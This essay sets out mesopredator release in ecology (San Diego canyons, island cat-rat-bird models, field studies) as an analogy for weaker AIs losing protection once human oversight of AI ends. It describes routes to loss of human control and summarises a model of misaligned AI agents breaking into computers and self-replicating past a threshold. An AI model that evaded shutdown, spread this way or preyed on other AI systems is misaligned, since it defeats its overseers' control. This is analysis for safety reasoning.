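# Mesopredator release as an analogy for removing human control over AI

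## What mesopredator release is and how the analogy to AI runs

Mesopredator release is the growth, spread or bolder behaviour of a middle-ranking predator after the predator above it declines. Ecologists have reported it on every continent except Antarctica, on land and in seas and lakes. The smaller animals that the middle-ranking predator eats often decline as a result, sometimes to local extinction.

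The effect also suggests an argument about artificial intelligence, in which people are the top predator, the strongest AI systems are the mesopredators, and weaker AI systems are the prey. If human control ended, the strongest systems might be free to prey on the weaker ones, which would have fared better with people in charge. The argument is hard to assess because it relies on ecological evidence of mixed quality and on guesses about how AIs would treat one another.

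### Rank in a food web

An apex predator is one that no other animal in its food web regularly hunts. A mesopredator is a predator in the middle of the web. In the scrub of coastal southern California, coyotes are the apex predators and kill foxes and domestic cats. The foxes and cats are mesopredators and kill small birds.

A predator's rank depends on the food web it lives in, so a species can gain or lose rank without changing. Coyotes rank lower in Yellowstone, where wolves kill them, than in places without wolves. Feral cats are mesopredators on much of the mainland and apex predators on many islands. Some researchers have tried to define mesopredators by body weight, for example 1 to 15 kilograms, but weight is a poor guide to which predators kill which, and a cut-off for mammals doesn't help classify rays or spiders. A mesopredator that rises in rank still differs from the predator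 it replaced. Where wolves are gone, coyotes may form larger packs and hunt larger game, but they still eat almost anything and live close to people.

Much of the killing between predators is intraguild predation, which means killing and eating a species that competes for the same food. A coyote that eats a fox gets a meal and removes a rival for rabbits.

### The San Diego canyons

Soulé, Bolger and colleagues introduced the term in 1988 in *Reconstructed Dynamics of Rapid Extinctions of Chaparral-Requiring Birds in Urban Habitat Islands*, a study of why birds were vanishing from San Diego's canyons. The city had grown around the canyons, leaving 37 patches of native scrub, or chaparral, of 0.4 to 104 hectares. The patches had been cut off for anywhere from two to more than eighty years. Teams walked each one at least three times and listed the scrub-dependent species they saw or heard,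 including wrentits, California thrashers and California quail. For roadrunners, coyotes and foxes, which are harder to spot, they sent questionnaires to people living on the canyon edges.

Each canyon then got a predator score of 3 if it had coyotes and no foxes, 2 if it had neither, and 1 if it had foxes, with or without coyotes. In a stepwise regression, the area of scrub alone accounted for 63% of the variation in the number of bird species. Adding the years since isolation raised this to 86%, and then adding the predator score raised it to 88%. Soulé and colleagues called the score a "minor but significant predictor".

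Soulé and colleagues explained that coyotes rarely eat birds. They eat mostly rabbits and rodents and occasionally a fox or cat, so a canyon without coyotes has more of the animals that do eat birds. Cats are the worst case because their owners feed them, so they don't starve when birds become scarce. One pet cat in Michigan ate 62 birds in 18 months, which would be enough to wipe out several of the rarer species in a small canyon. Earlier studies had found small predators and omnivores at four to ten times their normal abundance where large predators were missing. Soulé and colleagues named the general pattern "mesopredator release" and credited the word "mesopredator" to Larry Harris.

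This evidence is weak. The score groups canyons that had both foxes and coyotes with canyons that had only foxes, so it is a poor measure of coyote absence, and 28 of the 37 canyons scored 1. The five canyons with coyotes and no foxes had all been cut off for 20 years or less, and recently isolated canyons keep more of their birds anyway. The regression adjusts for age, but five canyons give it little data to work with. Soulé and colleagues gave predation a secondary role, alongside chance extinctions of tiny populations and the steady loss of scrub. A follow-up study in 1999 provided direct evidence that coyotes kill many of the city's cats.

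### Release and cascade

In 1988, the term referred to medium-sized mammals becoming more numerous. Ecologists have since widened it, and a standard definition from 2009 covers any expansion in the density or distribution of a middle-rank predator, or any change in its behaviour, that results from a decline in the density or distribution of an apex predator. Under this definition, release can happen without the apex predator disappearing or the mesopredator multiplying. For example, a fox counts as released if it starts hunting in the open by day because an apex predator has declined.

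The definition also does not cover effects on prey. The second step, called the cascade, occurs when the released mesopredator reduces the animals it eats. Release can occur without a cascade, for instance if the extra foxes live on rubbish, so a study that counts only foxes supports the first step but does not test the second.

Whether a cascade follows depends partly on the shape of the food web. In a linear web, the apex predator rarely eats the mesopredator's prey. Coyotes, for example, suppress foxes but eat few of the birds that foxes hunt, so removing coyotes exposes the birds to more foxes with almost no offsetting benefit. In a triangular web, the apex predator eats both the mesopredator and its prey. On many islands, cats eat rats and also the birds that rats attack, so removing the cats leaves the birds worse off only if the additional rats kill more birds than the cats did. Of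 32 trios of apex predator, mesopredator and prey that ecologists had studied by 2010, about 60% were linear and 40% triangular.

### The argument about AI

Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies mesopredator release by name to AI, so the argument below is a reconstruction and not any particular author's.

1. Humans now restrain the strongest AIs.
2. Without that restraint, those AIs would act more freely.
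3. Acting more freely, they would harm weaker AIs.
4. So weaker AIs have a reason to want human oversight to continue.

Human oversight here means people's power to monitor, correct, retrain, restrict or shut down AI systems. One AI is "stronger" than another, and the other "weaker", if it is better able to get its way when the two conflict, though it may not score higher on a benchmark. Harm in the third premise means something like predation, in which one AI, for its own ends, takes another's computing resources or access, disables it, or alters its goals. Misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended, are the most likely to do this.

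| Role | San Diego canyons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Apex predator | Coyotes | People with the power of oversight |
| Mesopredator | Foxes and cats | The strongest AIs |
| Prey | Scrub birds | Weaker AIs |
| Means of restraint | Killing foxes and cats | Monitoring, retraining, restriction, shutdown |
| Release | More foxes and cats | Strong AIs act more freely |
| Cascade | Fewer birds | Weaker AIs lose resources, function or goals |

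The first premise requires only partial restraint. Coyotes make life harder for foxes without controlling them, and human restraint of AI can likewise matter without being complete.

Premise 2 is close to true by definition, so the more interesting question is how oversight might end. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) lists three routes: companies and militaries depend so heavily on automation that people lose meaningful control, someone deliberately unleashes a powerful system, or automated AI research outruns its safeguards. On the first route, nobody decides to hand over authority. Managers give way to AI decision-makers because refusing would cost the firm money, and people gradually lose the skills they would need to take back control. This resembles a slow decline in coyotes, which the ecological definition also covers, but it means there may be no clear moment when the weaker AIs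 lose their protector.

Premises 1 and 2 correspond to release and premise 3 to the cascade, so evidence that unsupervised AIs act more freely does not support premise 3. A fox kills prey because it has to eat, but it is disputed whether a strong AI would have any comparable reason to attack a weaker one.

Even if all three premises are true, they aren't enough to establish the conclusion. People retrain, restrict and shut down weak AIs as well as strong ones, so this food web looks triangular, with the top predator eating both the mesopredator and its prey. If weaker AIs have goals or interests at stake, they gain from oversight only if it prevents more harm to them than it causes.

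But because rank is relative, the argument also applies to more AIs. Every AI except the strongest is weaker than some other AI, and the strongest can expect a stronger successor, just as coyotes are the top predators only until wolves return. An AI that ranks in the middle this year may be among the weakest next year.

### What makes an analogy good

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form of such arguments. Two cases, the source and the target, share some known features, and the source has a further feature, so the target plausibly has it too. Here the canyons are the source, AI is the target, and the further feature is harm to those at the bottom.

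The number of similarities doesn't show whether an argument by analogy is good. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, and "is congruent with", applied to line segments, both hold between a thing and itself, run in both directions and pass along a chain. Swans of the same colour tend to flock together, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do. Similarities are easy to list, so the table above should not make anyone more confident in the analogy.

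The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The features that the two cases share must be causally related, in the source, to the feature being inferred in the target, and nothing essential to that causal relation may be known to fail in the target. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Under Hesse's conditions, that analogy became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the causal condition is too strict. Benjamin Franklin guessed that metal points would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve other properties with laboratory electricity. There was no known causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but his guess was reasonable.

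Paul Bartha's 2010 version is looser and more useful here. It requires a clear connection, causal or not, between the shared features and the predicted one in the source. There must also be some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it. In the canyons, the connection is that coyotes kill foxes and cats, and fewer foxes and cats means fewer dead birds. For AI, oversight must hold back strong AIs in particular, and strong AIs must have something to gain at weaker ones' expense. It doesn't matter that AIs have no bodies. It could matter a good deal that they copy themselves instead of breeding if release works through numbers, but much less if it works through behaviour.

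People use some arguments by analogy to show that a conclusion is probable, and others only to show that it deserves investigation. The analogy between coyotes and AI is much more likely to succeed at the second.

### Other borrowings from biology

Arguments like this one are common in debates about AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* collects 55 analogies for AI, including an organism, an animal, an evolutionary process and humanity's evolutionary successor. It also suggests that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose. That seems right for a metaphor that frames a policy debate, but not for the argument above, whose third premise is a prediction and can be false.

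Writers assign the roles very differently. Stephenson, in *Remarks on AI from NZ*, takes comfort from the stable position people have found in an ecosystem they share with big predators, horses and swarming animals, and likens chatbots such as ChatGPT to lapdogs. Here people are one animal among many, and no other creature depends on them to hold the predators back. *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* uses similar material to reach the hopeful conclusion that powerful agents with divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference. But that claim covers agents that are powerful relative to each other, which excludes weaker AIs facing much stronger ones.

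*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses the evolutionary record of general intelligence to assess the prospects of artificial general intelligence, and concedes that AI systems differ from organisms in substrate, reproduction and energy needs. By Bartha's test, listing these differences does little to show whether the analogy holds until someone shows which of them affect the mechanism.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show what a more careful transfer looks like. They start from the Allee effect, which takes its name from an ecologist who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a lone one. In its strong form, a population below some critical size shrinks and one above it grows. Crawley and Tanaka carry over the growth equation and leave the fish behind. Their population consists of $N$ misaligned AI agents that work together to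 break into computers and start more agents:

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

Here $\tau$ is the length of one attempt, $p(N)$ is the chance that it succeeds, $\kappa$ is the number of new agents per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the share of agents lost during the attempt. The population grows when $p(N)$ exceeds $\mu/\kappa$. Because agents pool their discoveries, $p(N)$ rises with $N$, so the population must exceed a threshold size to grow. With illustrative values, the break-even success rate is 20%. A group of 16 agents succeeds only 10% of the time and dies out, while a group of more than about 463 keeps growing. Crawley and Tanaka list their assumptions, including that hardware never runs short, and do not claim that any present population is near its threshold.

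They do not discuss mesopredator release, but their $\mu$ reflects human oversight because it includes losses from detection and shutdown. Halving $\mu$ in their example lowers the break-even rate to 10%, which reduces the threshold from about 463 agents to 16. This is release in an explicit but simplified form. The model has no weaker AIs for the growing population to prey on, though the population can grow by recruiting AI systems that are already running, which is the closest equivalent.

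## Mathematical models of removing a top predator

Crawley and Tanaka's equation follows a single population, so it can describe a release but not a cascade, which needs at least three: the top predator, the mesopredator and the prey. Ecologists have built several three-population models for oceanic islands, where sealing and whaling boats brought rats and people later brought cats, often to control the rats. At least 80 islands have both cats and rats. Introduced predators were a major cause of 42% of past extinctions of island birds, and conservationists usually target the cats first because cats do the most obvious harm. Ecologists built the models to find out whether removing the cats could harm the birds by letting the rats increase.

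### Cats, rats and birds

Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara published the model that later work has built on in 1999. It tracks the numbers of birds ($B$), rats ($R$) and cats ($C$). As Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005), in *Cats protecting birds revisited*, restate them, the equations are:

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = r_b B\left(1-\frac{B}{K_b}\right) - \frac{B}{S+B}\,\eta_b R - \frac{B}{B+R}\,\mu_b C$$

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = r_r R\left(1-\frac{\eta_b\eta_s R}{\eta_b S+\eta_s B}\right) - \frac{R}{B+R}\,\mu_r C$$

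$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r_c C\left(1-\frac{\mu_b\mu_r C}{\mu_r B+\mu_b R}\right)$$

The first term in the bird equation is ordinary growth, in which birds multiply at rate $r_b$ while scarce and level off at $K_b$, the most the island can hold. The second term is the number of birds that rats kill. A rat that ate only birds would eat $\eta_b$ of them a year, but rats also eat seeds, leaves and invertebrates, whose quantity $S$ stays fixed. Each rat therefore kills $\eta_b$ times the birds' share of its food, $B/(S+B)$. The last term is the number of birds that cats kill. Cats eat birds and rats in proportion to their numbers, and a cat that ate only one of them would eat $\mu_b$ birds or $\mu_r$ rats a year.

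The rat population grows at rate $r_r$ toward a limit that depends on the food available. The fraction in the brackets is the number of rats divided by this limit, $B/\eta_b + S/\eta_s$, which is how many rats the birds and the other food could support ($\eta_s$ is the amount of other food a rat would eat in a year). The last term is the number of rats that cats kill. The cat population grows at rate $r_c$ toward a limit of $B/\mu_b + R/\mu_r$, because birds and rats are the cats' only food.

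Courchamp, Langlais and Sugihara found that either cats or rats alone can wipe out the birds. When both predators are present, the outcome depends on the model's parameters. All three species may settle into stable numbers, the cats and rats may survive after the birds die out, or the cats may wipe out the rats but not the birds. In some cases, therefore, cats prevent rats from eliminating the birds.

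The equations show why if the birds are very scarce. Without cats, the rats settle at $S/\eta_s$ and kill the remaining birds at a yearly rate of $\eta_b/\eta_s$, so the birds recover only if $r_b$ is larger than that. With cats, the rats settle at a number smaller by the fraction $1/r_r$ (if $r_r$ is 1 or less, they die out), and the cats kill birds at a rate of $\mu_b/\mu_r$. The birds then recover only if

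$$r_b > \frac{\eta_b}{\eta_s}\left(1-\frac{1}{r_r}\right) + \frac{\mu_b}{\mu_r}$$

Suppose that scarce birds grow at 0.6 a year and that rats without cats kill them at 0.8 a year, so the birds decline at 0.2 a year. If $r_r$ is 2, cats halve the number of rats, and the remaining rats kill birds at 0.4 a year. If the cats themselves kill birds at 0.1 a year, the birds grow at 0.1 a year. But if the cats kill birds at 0.5 a year, the birds decline at 0.3 a year, faster than with rats alone. Cats protect birds here only if they eat fewer birds than the missing rats would have eaten.

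### The rebuilt model and two degrees of release

Fan and colleagues accepted these conclusions as plausible but thought the equations were badly built. With no birds, each cat kills $\mu_r$ rats a year whether the island has fifty rats or fifty thousand. The equations also leave out interference, in which predators waste time on one another, though field and laboratory studies often find it. The modelled populations never cycle, though real populations that people have disturbed often do.

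Their replacement starts from how a cat spends its time. A cat searches, handles the birds it has caught, handles the rats it has caught, and wastes time on encounters with other cats. The number of birds it catches per unit of time is then

$$\frac{\alpha_{cb}B}{1+\alpha_{cb}t_{chb}B+\alpha_{cr}t_{chr}R+\alpha_{cc}t_{cw}(C-1)}$$

Here $\alpha_{cb}$ and $\alpha_{cr}$ are the cat's efficiency at finding birds and rats, $t_{chb}$ and $t_{chr}$ are the handling times for one bird and one rat, $\alpha_{cc}$ is how often it meets another cat, and $t_{cw}$ is the time it loses at each meeting. A cat catches few birds if birds are rare, and no more than it has time to handle if they are common. It catches fewer if many rats or other cats take up its time. Fan and colleagues gave the rats a similar time budget. They also removed the predators' growth ceilings, so rats and cats die at fixed rates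 and increase only by eating.

In this model, the three species can't all die out together. Any one or two of them can disappear, except that cats can't survive alone. The remaining species may settle at steady numbers or, in some cases, rise and fall in cycles. Fan and colleagues then raised the cats' death rate, as a control programme would, and the rats multiplied. They called the release severe if the rats drove the birds extinct, and mild if the birds declined but survived.

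They gave a threshold for severe release:

$$d_r < b_2\left(1-\frac{r\sigma}{a_1}\right)$$

Here $d_r$ is the rats' death rate, $b_2$ is the rate at which uncrowded rats breed on food other than birds, and $r$ is the birds' growth rate. The ratio $a_1/\sigma$ is the highest rate at which rats could kill off scarce birds, however many rats there were. The inequality therefore holds if rats that live entirely on other food are numerous enough to kill birds faster than the birds can breed. This is why extra food for a mesopredator is dangerous to its prey, as it was in San Diego, where cats kept hunting scarce birds because their owners fed them.

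In one simulation by Fan and colleagues, the rats' death rate was 0.38, just below the threshold of 0.4. All three species lived together until the researchers raised the cats' death rate, first by 0.2 and then by 0.5. Both the cats and the birds then died out. In another simulation, the rats' death rate was 0.3, above the threshold of 0.25, and the birds survived the loss of the cats but in lower numbers. In others, the birds did better without cats.

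The threshold has no term for cats, so it shows whether the birds could live with rats alone but not whether the cats were protecting them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that some bird populations below the threshold are already dying out with cats present, so removing the cats can't be what dooms those populations.

Fan and colleagues advise controlling the rats first, or both predators at once. If the rats' death rate is below the threshold, people would have to raise it above the threshold before removing cats helps. But starting with the rats is also risky, because hungry cats may turn to the birds. Fan and colleagues cite a New Zealand forest where stoats changed their diet after people poisoned the rats.

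### A rule of thumb with three numbers

The rebuilt model has sixteen parameters, and few conservationists could measure them all on a real island. A rule of thumb from 2009 needs only three numbers. $X$ is how strongly cats suppress birds, $Y$ is how strongly cats suppress rats, and $Z$ is how strongly rats suppress birds. Each is the amount by which the suppressed population's growth rate would rise if that predation stopped. Starting from stable populations, the birds gain from the removal of the cats only if

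$$X > Y \times Z$$

Suppose that ending cat predation would add 0.10 to the birds' yearly growth rate and 0.5 to the rats', and that ending rat predation would add 0.3 to the birds'. Then $Y \times Z$ is 0.15, which is more than the $X$ of 0.10, so removing the cats harms the birds. If the cats had been eating more birds, so that $X$ was 0.25, removing the cats would help the birds.

| Case | $X$ | $Y$ | $Z$ | $Y \times Z$ | Birds' growth rate after removal |
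|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats eat few birds | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Falls by 0.05 |
| Cats eat many birds | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Rises by 0.10 |
| Top predator eats no birds | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | Falls by 0.15 |

Taken literally, the rule has a problem with its units. $X$ is a rate per year, while $Y \times Z$ is a rate per year multiplied by another rate per year. If the rates in the first row were measured per month, each would be a twelfth as large. $X$ would be about 0.008 and $Y \times Z$ about 0.001, so the rule would predict that the birds gain, the opposite of its prediction for the same island with yearly rates.

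The rule makes sense if $Y$ is instead the proportion by which the rats increase once the cats are gone. If the birds' death rate from rats is now 0.3 a year and rat numbers rise by 50%, that rate will rise by 0.15, which can be compared directly with the 0.10 that the cats no longer cause. The scarce-bird condition from the 1999 equations similarly compares the deaths the cats cause directly with the deaths that additional rats would cause if the cats were gone.

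Even then, the rule is rough. It assumes that each rat eats the same number of birds however many rats there are, but in the Fan model each rat eats fewer when rats are crowded. It leaves out the rats' food supply, so a large $Y$ may mean little if the rats soon run out of food. It also leaves out timing, and rats can multiply for years before slow-breeding birds show the effect. The three strengths are also hard to estimate in the field, because predators and prey both respond to habitat.

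The rule also leaves out competition among the prey. In the simulations of *Deleting species from model food webs*, the prey of a deleted predator were about twice as likely to go extinct as the average species. The most likely explanation is that the predator had been limiting the strongest competitor, which then crowded out the others. A prey species can therefore suffer from the loss of its predator even without a mesopredator.

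### Linear and triangular webs under the rule

In a linear food web, such as that of coyotes, foxes and scrub birds, $X$ is close to zero. Any real suppression at the other two links then makes $Y \times Z$ larger than $X$, so prey numbers fall when the top predator is removed. The size of the decline depends on $Y$ and $Z$, and it may be too small to notice if foxes are short of food or take only birds that would have died anyway.

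The AI case seems to form a triangular web, in which $X$ is large enough to affect the result, which could go either way.

Whether a food web is linear depends on which prey is considered. Coyotes and foxes both eat rabbits and rodents, so the web of coyotes, foxes and rabbits is triangular, even though the web of coyotes, foxes and birds is linear. Removing the coyotes could hurt the birds and help the rabbits. Rogers and Heard (2000), in *The Mesopredator Release Hypothesis*, give an example with smaller animals. In 1990 Spiller and Schoener removed lizards from a food web in which lizards ate spiders and spiders ate plant-eating insects. Midges did less damage to the plants, as expected if there were more spiders and fewer midges. But homopterans, a group of sap-sucking insects, did more damage. Lizards eat homopterans but not midges, so removing the lizards freed homopterans from a direct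 predator but affected midges only through the spiders.

### Long-lived seabirds

The models of Courchamp and Fan count all bird deaths the same way, whether a cat killed a breeding adult or a rat killed a chick. *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey* (Russell, Lecomte and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes adult deaths from chick deaths. Cats are big enough to kill both adult seabirds and chicks, while rats generally kill only chicks, except in very small seabird species.

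The prey in the model is a medium-sized petrel, a seabird that lays one egg a year and spends its first five years at sea, out of reach of both predators. The figures for the bird come mainly from the dark-rumped petrel of Hawaii, and some of the predation rates come from Barau's petrel on Réunion.

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Adult birds the island can hold | 100,000 |
| Adults that breed each year | 90% |
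| Yearly deaths without predators: adults | 7% |
| Yearly deaths without predators: juveniles at sea | 20% |
| Yearly deaths without predators: fledglings | 34% |
| Growth rate of the bird population | 3% a year |
| Growth rate of cats | 0.25 a year |
| Growth rate of rats | 4 a year |
| Yearly kills per cat | 244 rats, 70 adult birds, 22 fledglings |
| Yearly kills per rat | 8 fledglings |

The kill rates are maximums, which the model scales down by the prey's share of the predator's available food. Cats can also eat lizards called skinks, and rats can eat vegetation.

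At these death rates, only about one fledgling in five survives to breed, so killing one adult harms the population about as much as killing five fledglings. At full rates, a cat kills the equivalent of roughly 75 adults a year and a rat fewer than two. One cat therefore does about as much damage as forty rats, which makes $X$ in the rule of thumb very large.

Russell and colleagues modelled a healthy bird population after the arrival of a single pregnant rat, a single pregnant cat, or both. With rats alone, the birds declined over 50 years to a lower but stable number. With cats alone, the birds went extinct within 50 years. The same happened with both predators, even though the cats kept rat numbers down somewhat.

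In the model, cats were then introduced to an island that already had rats, and killing of the cats began 40 years later. Killing 20% of the cats a year did not save the birds, but killing 80% a year, which amounts to eradication within about five years, did. The rats increased strongly only where they had plenty of vegetation to eat, and even there the increase made little difference to the birds' recovery. The birds took about 500 years to reach a stable number, with rats still present. Changing the parameters by 10% either way didn't alter these results.

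This is good evidence that removing a top predator can help the prey even when mesopredator release follows. The model is less convincing on why the extra rats do so little harm, because it assumes that rats eat fledglings and vegetation in proportion to how much there is of each. On an island with 20,000 fledglings and 100,000 units of vegetation, the formulas give about 2,800 rats once the population reaches the limit of its food, and these rats kill 19% of the fledglings in a year. With ten times the vegetation, there are about 5,800 rats, but they kill only 5%, because vegetation makes up more of their diet. The finding that more rats do less harm therefore follows largely from the model's assumption about diet. Russell and colleagues concede that introduced rats often prefer birds to vegetation, but expect that adding this preference would change little.

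That expectation is reasonable for mild preferences and doubtful for strong ones. Even if rats killed every fledgling, the adult population would shrink by only 7% a year once the juveniles at sea had all returned, whereas the harm from cats has no such limit. But a decline of 7% a year for fifty years is a loss of 97%. The birds' long lives give them time to recover from a release, but don't protect them from rats that keep them from ever breeding successfully.

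Russell and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier ones because Courchamp and Fan modelled an average bird with the traits of a small, fast-breeding species, such as a forest songbird. For such a bird, losing eggs and chicks matters more, and rats can do more of the damage. The earlier modellers also looked at the stable numbers that populations eventually reach, while many real islands are still changing after a recent invasion. The two sets of models are therefore compatible, and Russell and colleagues call for more work on fast-breeding prey.

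Petrels on Little Barrier Island in New Zealand raised fewer chicks after cats were removed, but Russell and colleagues point out that without figures for adult survival, breeding success can't show whether the population shrank.

### When theory predicts a release

Ecologists have not agreed on the exact conditions for mesopredator release. *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect* (Takimoto and Nishijima, 2022) lists five models of the effect published between 1999 and 2016 and still describes the effect's theoretical conditions as "elusive". Most theory about intraguild predation is instead about how two predators can coexist if one eats the other.

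Holt and Polis (1997), in *A Theoretical Framework for Intraguild Predation*, found that both predators can persist only if the mesopredator is better at exploiting their shared prey and the top predator gains substantially from eating the mesopredator. Otherwise the top predator eliminates the mesopredator by competition or predation, or cannot survive itself. Being better at exploiting the prey means being able to survive on less of it, so when both predators do persist, removing the top predator leaves fewer prey in the model.

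Prey are more numerous with the top predator than without it. *Alternative Prey and the Dynamics of Intraguild Predation* (Holt and Huxel, 2007) includes this result in its summary of the 1997 models. A mesopredator that lives alone with its prey eats them down to the level where its births just balance its deaths. A top predator adds to those deaths, so the mesopredator needs more prey to maintain its numbers, and the prey settle at a higher level. This is true even if the top predator also eats the prey. In the simplest theory, removing the top predator therefore always reduces the prey population in the long run, provided that all three species were coexisting.

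The argument holds only if the shared prey limit the mesopredator. Real mesopredators usually have other food, and Holt and Huxel show that a mesopredator with other food can survive without being the better competitor. The extra food may also support so many of both predators that together they wipe out the shared prey. In that case, the prey do badly even with the top predator present, and removing it may make no difference. Other food can cause large population cycles or stabilize the populations, depending on which species eat it and how much they gain.

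Mesopredator release also depends on productivity, meaning how much food a habitat generates. In the Holt and Polis models, the mesopredator dominates in poor habitats, the top predator dominates in rich ones, and the two coexist in between. In a poor habitat, there are few top predators to remove, and food limits the mesopredator anyway. In a rich one, the top predator keeps the mesopredator well below what the food would support, so the mesopredator can increase more when the top predator is removed. But Aunapuu, Oksanen and colleagues (2010), in *Intraguild predation and interspecific co-existence between predatory endotherms*, object that mesopredators are common in productive places, where the models predict that top predators replace them.

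The same models can have alternative stable states, in which the outcome depends on the starting numbers of each species. Holt and Polis found these especially likely if the top predator gets little benefit from eating the mesopredator. In such cases, a release may be hard to undo, because the mesopredator could already be numerous enough to keep out a few returning top predators.

Rogers and Heard used food chain theory to identify three conditions for mesopredator release. The predators must be efficient, meaning able to keep their prey well below the numbers its food supply could support. The top predator must not eat much of the mesopredator's prey. And there must be few kinds of top predator, or all of them must disappear together.

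Rogers and Heard judged that birds nesting on or near the ground in eastern North America broadly met these conditions. The mesopredators are raccoons, opossums and skunks, which live mostly on other food and eat eggs and nestlings when they find them, so they don't decline when birds do. Across 125 estimates for landbirds in temperate regions, predators destroyed an average of 48% of nests, ranging from 11% to 99%. Coyotes and wolves sometimes raid nests, but Rogers and Heard thought this mattered much less than these predators' effect on raccoons. People had also wiped out wolves and big cats over roughly the same period, so no other large mammal was left to take their place.

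The last condition is about substitutes. If one of several top predators vanishes, another may eat the mesopredators it would have eaten. Coyotes have since spread into much of the region, so the effect of bringing back wolves may depend on whether coyotes are already present and how the two species interact. Substitution also happens lower in the food web. Raccoons may multiply after the loss of wolves and eat more eggs, but if snakes would have eaten those eggs anyway, the birds lose no more eggs than before. This is why theory predicts the largest effects in places with few species, such as small islands.

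Rogers and Heard add that all this is equilibrium theory, which assumes that predation and competition set local numbers. Bird populations often don't fit that assumption, because storms and other disturbances change their numbers, and a wood where nearly every nest fails may still be full of birds that hatched elsewhere. A count of adults in such a wood could miss a severe cascade.

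## Field comparisons of places with and without a top predator

Three-species models show that losing a top predator can help or harm its prey, depending on quantities that few people have measured in the wild. Field ecologists study the effect more directly by counting the smaller predators and the prey in places with and without the top predator, or in one place before and after the top predator declined. Most of the evidence for mesopredator release comes from such comparisons.

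Places without a top predator usually differ in other ways too. Large predators need a lot of room and come into conflict with people, so they disappear first from land that people have cleared, farmed or built on. That land often gives smaller predators more food, such as crops, rubbish and pet food. Foxes could therefore be common where wolves are missing even if wolves had no effect on foxes.

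Suppose a region has 50 farmed districts with 20 foxes each and 50 forested districts with 5 foxes each, and wolves have no effect on these numbers. Wolves live in 5 of the farmed districts and 45 of the forested ones. The districts with wolves then average 6.5 foxes and those without average 18.5, so wolves seem to cut fox numbers by nearly two-thirds even though they have no effect. Comparing farmed districts only with farmed ones, and forested only with forested, removes the error, but researchers can do this only if they know that farmland matters and have measured it.

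### San Diego's canyons, ten years later

Soulé returned to the San Diego canyons in the 1990s, this time to measure the predators themselves. Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, surveyed 28 of the original fragments, which ranged from 2 to 102 hectares and had been isolated by the city for 11 to 95 years. They set up stations every 250 metres to record animal tracks and checked them on five consecutive days in each season for a year. They used droppings and automatic cameras to confirm which species were there. The smaller predators were native grey foxes, raccoons and striped skunks, and non-native domestic cats and opossums. In the spring of 1997, at least two teams of observers surveyed each fragment, making at least three visits in total, and recorded which of eight scrub-dwelling bird species still lived there.

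Fragments that coyotes never visited had a mean mesopredator index of 1.17, compared with 0.52 in fragments that coyotes visited at least once. The index is the number of visits to track stations divided by the survey effort, and Crooks and Soulé put it on a logarithmic scale for their analyses. These figures therefore don't mean that there were twice as many animals, and the number of visits can also depend on how bold the animals are.

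Large fragments hold more coyotes and more birds, so Crooks and Soulé adjusted for each fragment's size, age and distance from other fragments. After adjustment, coyote abundance was still the best predictor of the total mesopredator index and of the indices for foxes and opossums. Small fragment size was the best predictor for cats, because small fragments have more houses around them relative to their area. Skunks showed no clear relation to coyotes.

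The number of bird species depended most on fragment size and age, with the most species in large fragments recently surrounded by the city. Size, age and the presence of coyotes together accounted for 89% of the variation. When Crooks and Soulé used the mesopredator index in place of coyote presence, the figure was 74%, hardly more than size and age explain alone. This is a problem for the theory, because if coyotes help birds by holding back smaller predators, a good count of those predators should predict the number of bird species about as well as coyote presence does. Track stations may be a poor way to count smaller predators, especially cats that hunt from back gardens. Or coyotes may persist in canyons that suit birds for some other reason, such as a link to open country.

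The 13 fragments that coyotes visited only some of the time are better evidence, because each can be compared with itself over time. Smaller predators left more tracks there in quarters when coyotes were absent than when they were present. The difference was clear for foxes, cats and skunks, but not for opossums or raccoons. It can't be due to a canyon's size or age, which hardly change in three months, but it could be due to the time of year, since coyotes might come and go with the seasons. In the five fragments that Crooks and Soulé surveyed for a second year, visits by smaller predators again rose as coyote visits fell, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.79.

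Three months is also too short for foxes to multiply much, so most of the change must have come from animals moving in or venturing out more. That counts as release under the wider definition but is weak evidence about long-run numbers. Some of the change in cats came from people, as 46% of the cat owners surveyed restricted their cat's time outdoors when they believed coyotes were in the canyon.

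Coyotes also killed cats. Cat remains turned up in 21% of 219 coyote droppings, and coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats. Crooks and Soulé used questionnaires to estimate the surviving cats' effect on wildlife. Of the households bordering the canyons, 32% had cats, with an average of 1.7 each. Owners let 77% of these cats outdoors, and 84% of the outdoor cats brought home prey. At these rates, a canyon of about 20 hectares with 100 houses around it has about 35 hunting cats, where it might support one or two pairs of foxes or coyotes. If each cat brings home 15 birds a year, the total is about 525. Some bird populations in canyons of this size had ten members or fewer.

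The estimate relies on owners' reports, and Crooks and Soulé did not say how many of the birds were at-risk scrub species. Of the 21 birds they identified, 20 were native. If cats are the main threat, San Diego is an unusual case of mesopredator release, because people feed the cats and decide whether they go outside.

### Devils and cats in Tasmania

San Diego's growth changed both the coyotes and the habitat, but in Tasmania a disease removed most of the top predators without changing the land. The Tasmanian devil, a marsupial of 6 to 14 kilograms, became the island's apex predator when the larger thylacine died out in the twentieth century. In 1996 researchers discovered a contagious cancer among devils in the north-east. It has since spread over about 80% of their range and cut their numbers by 80% on average.

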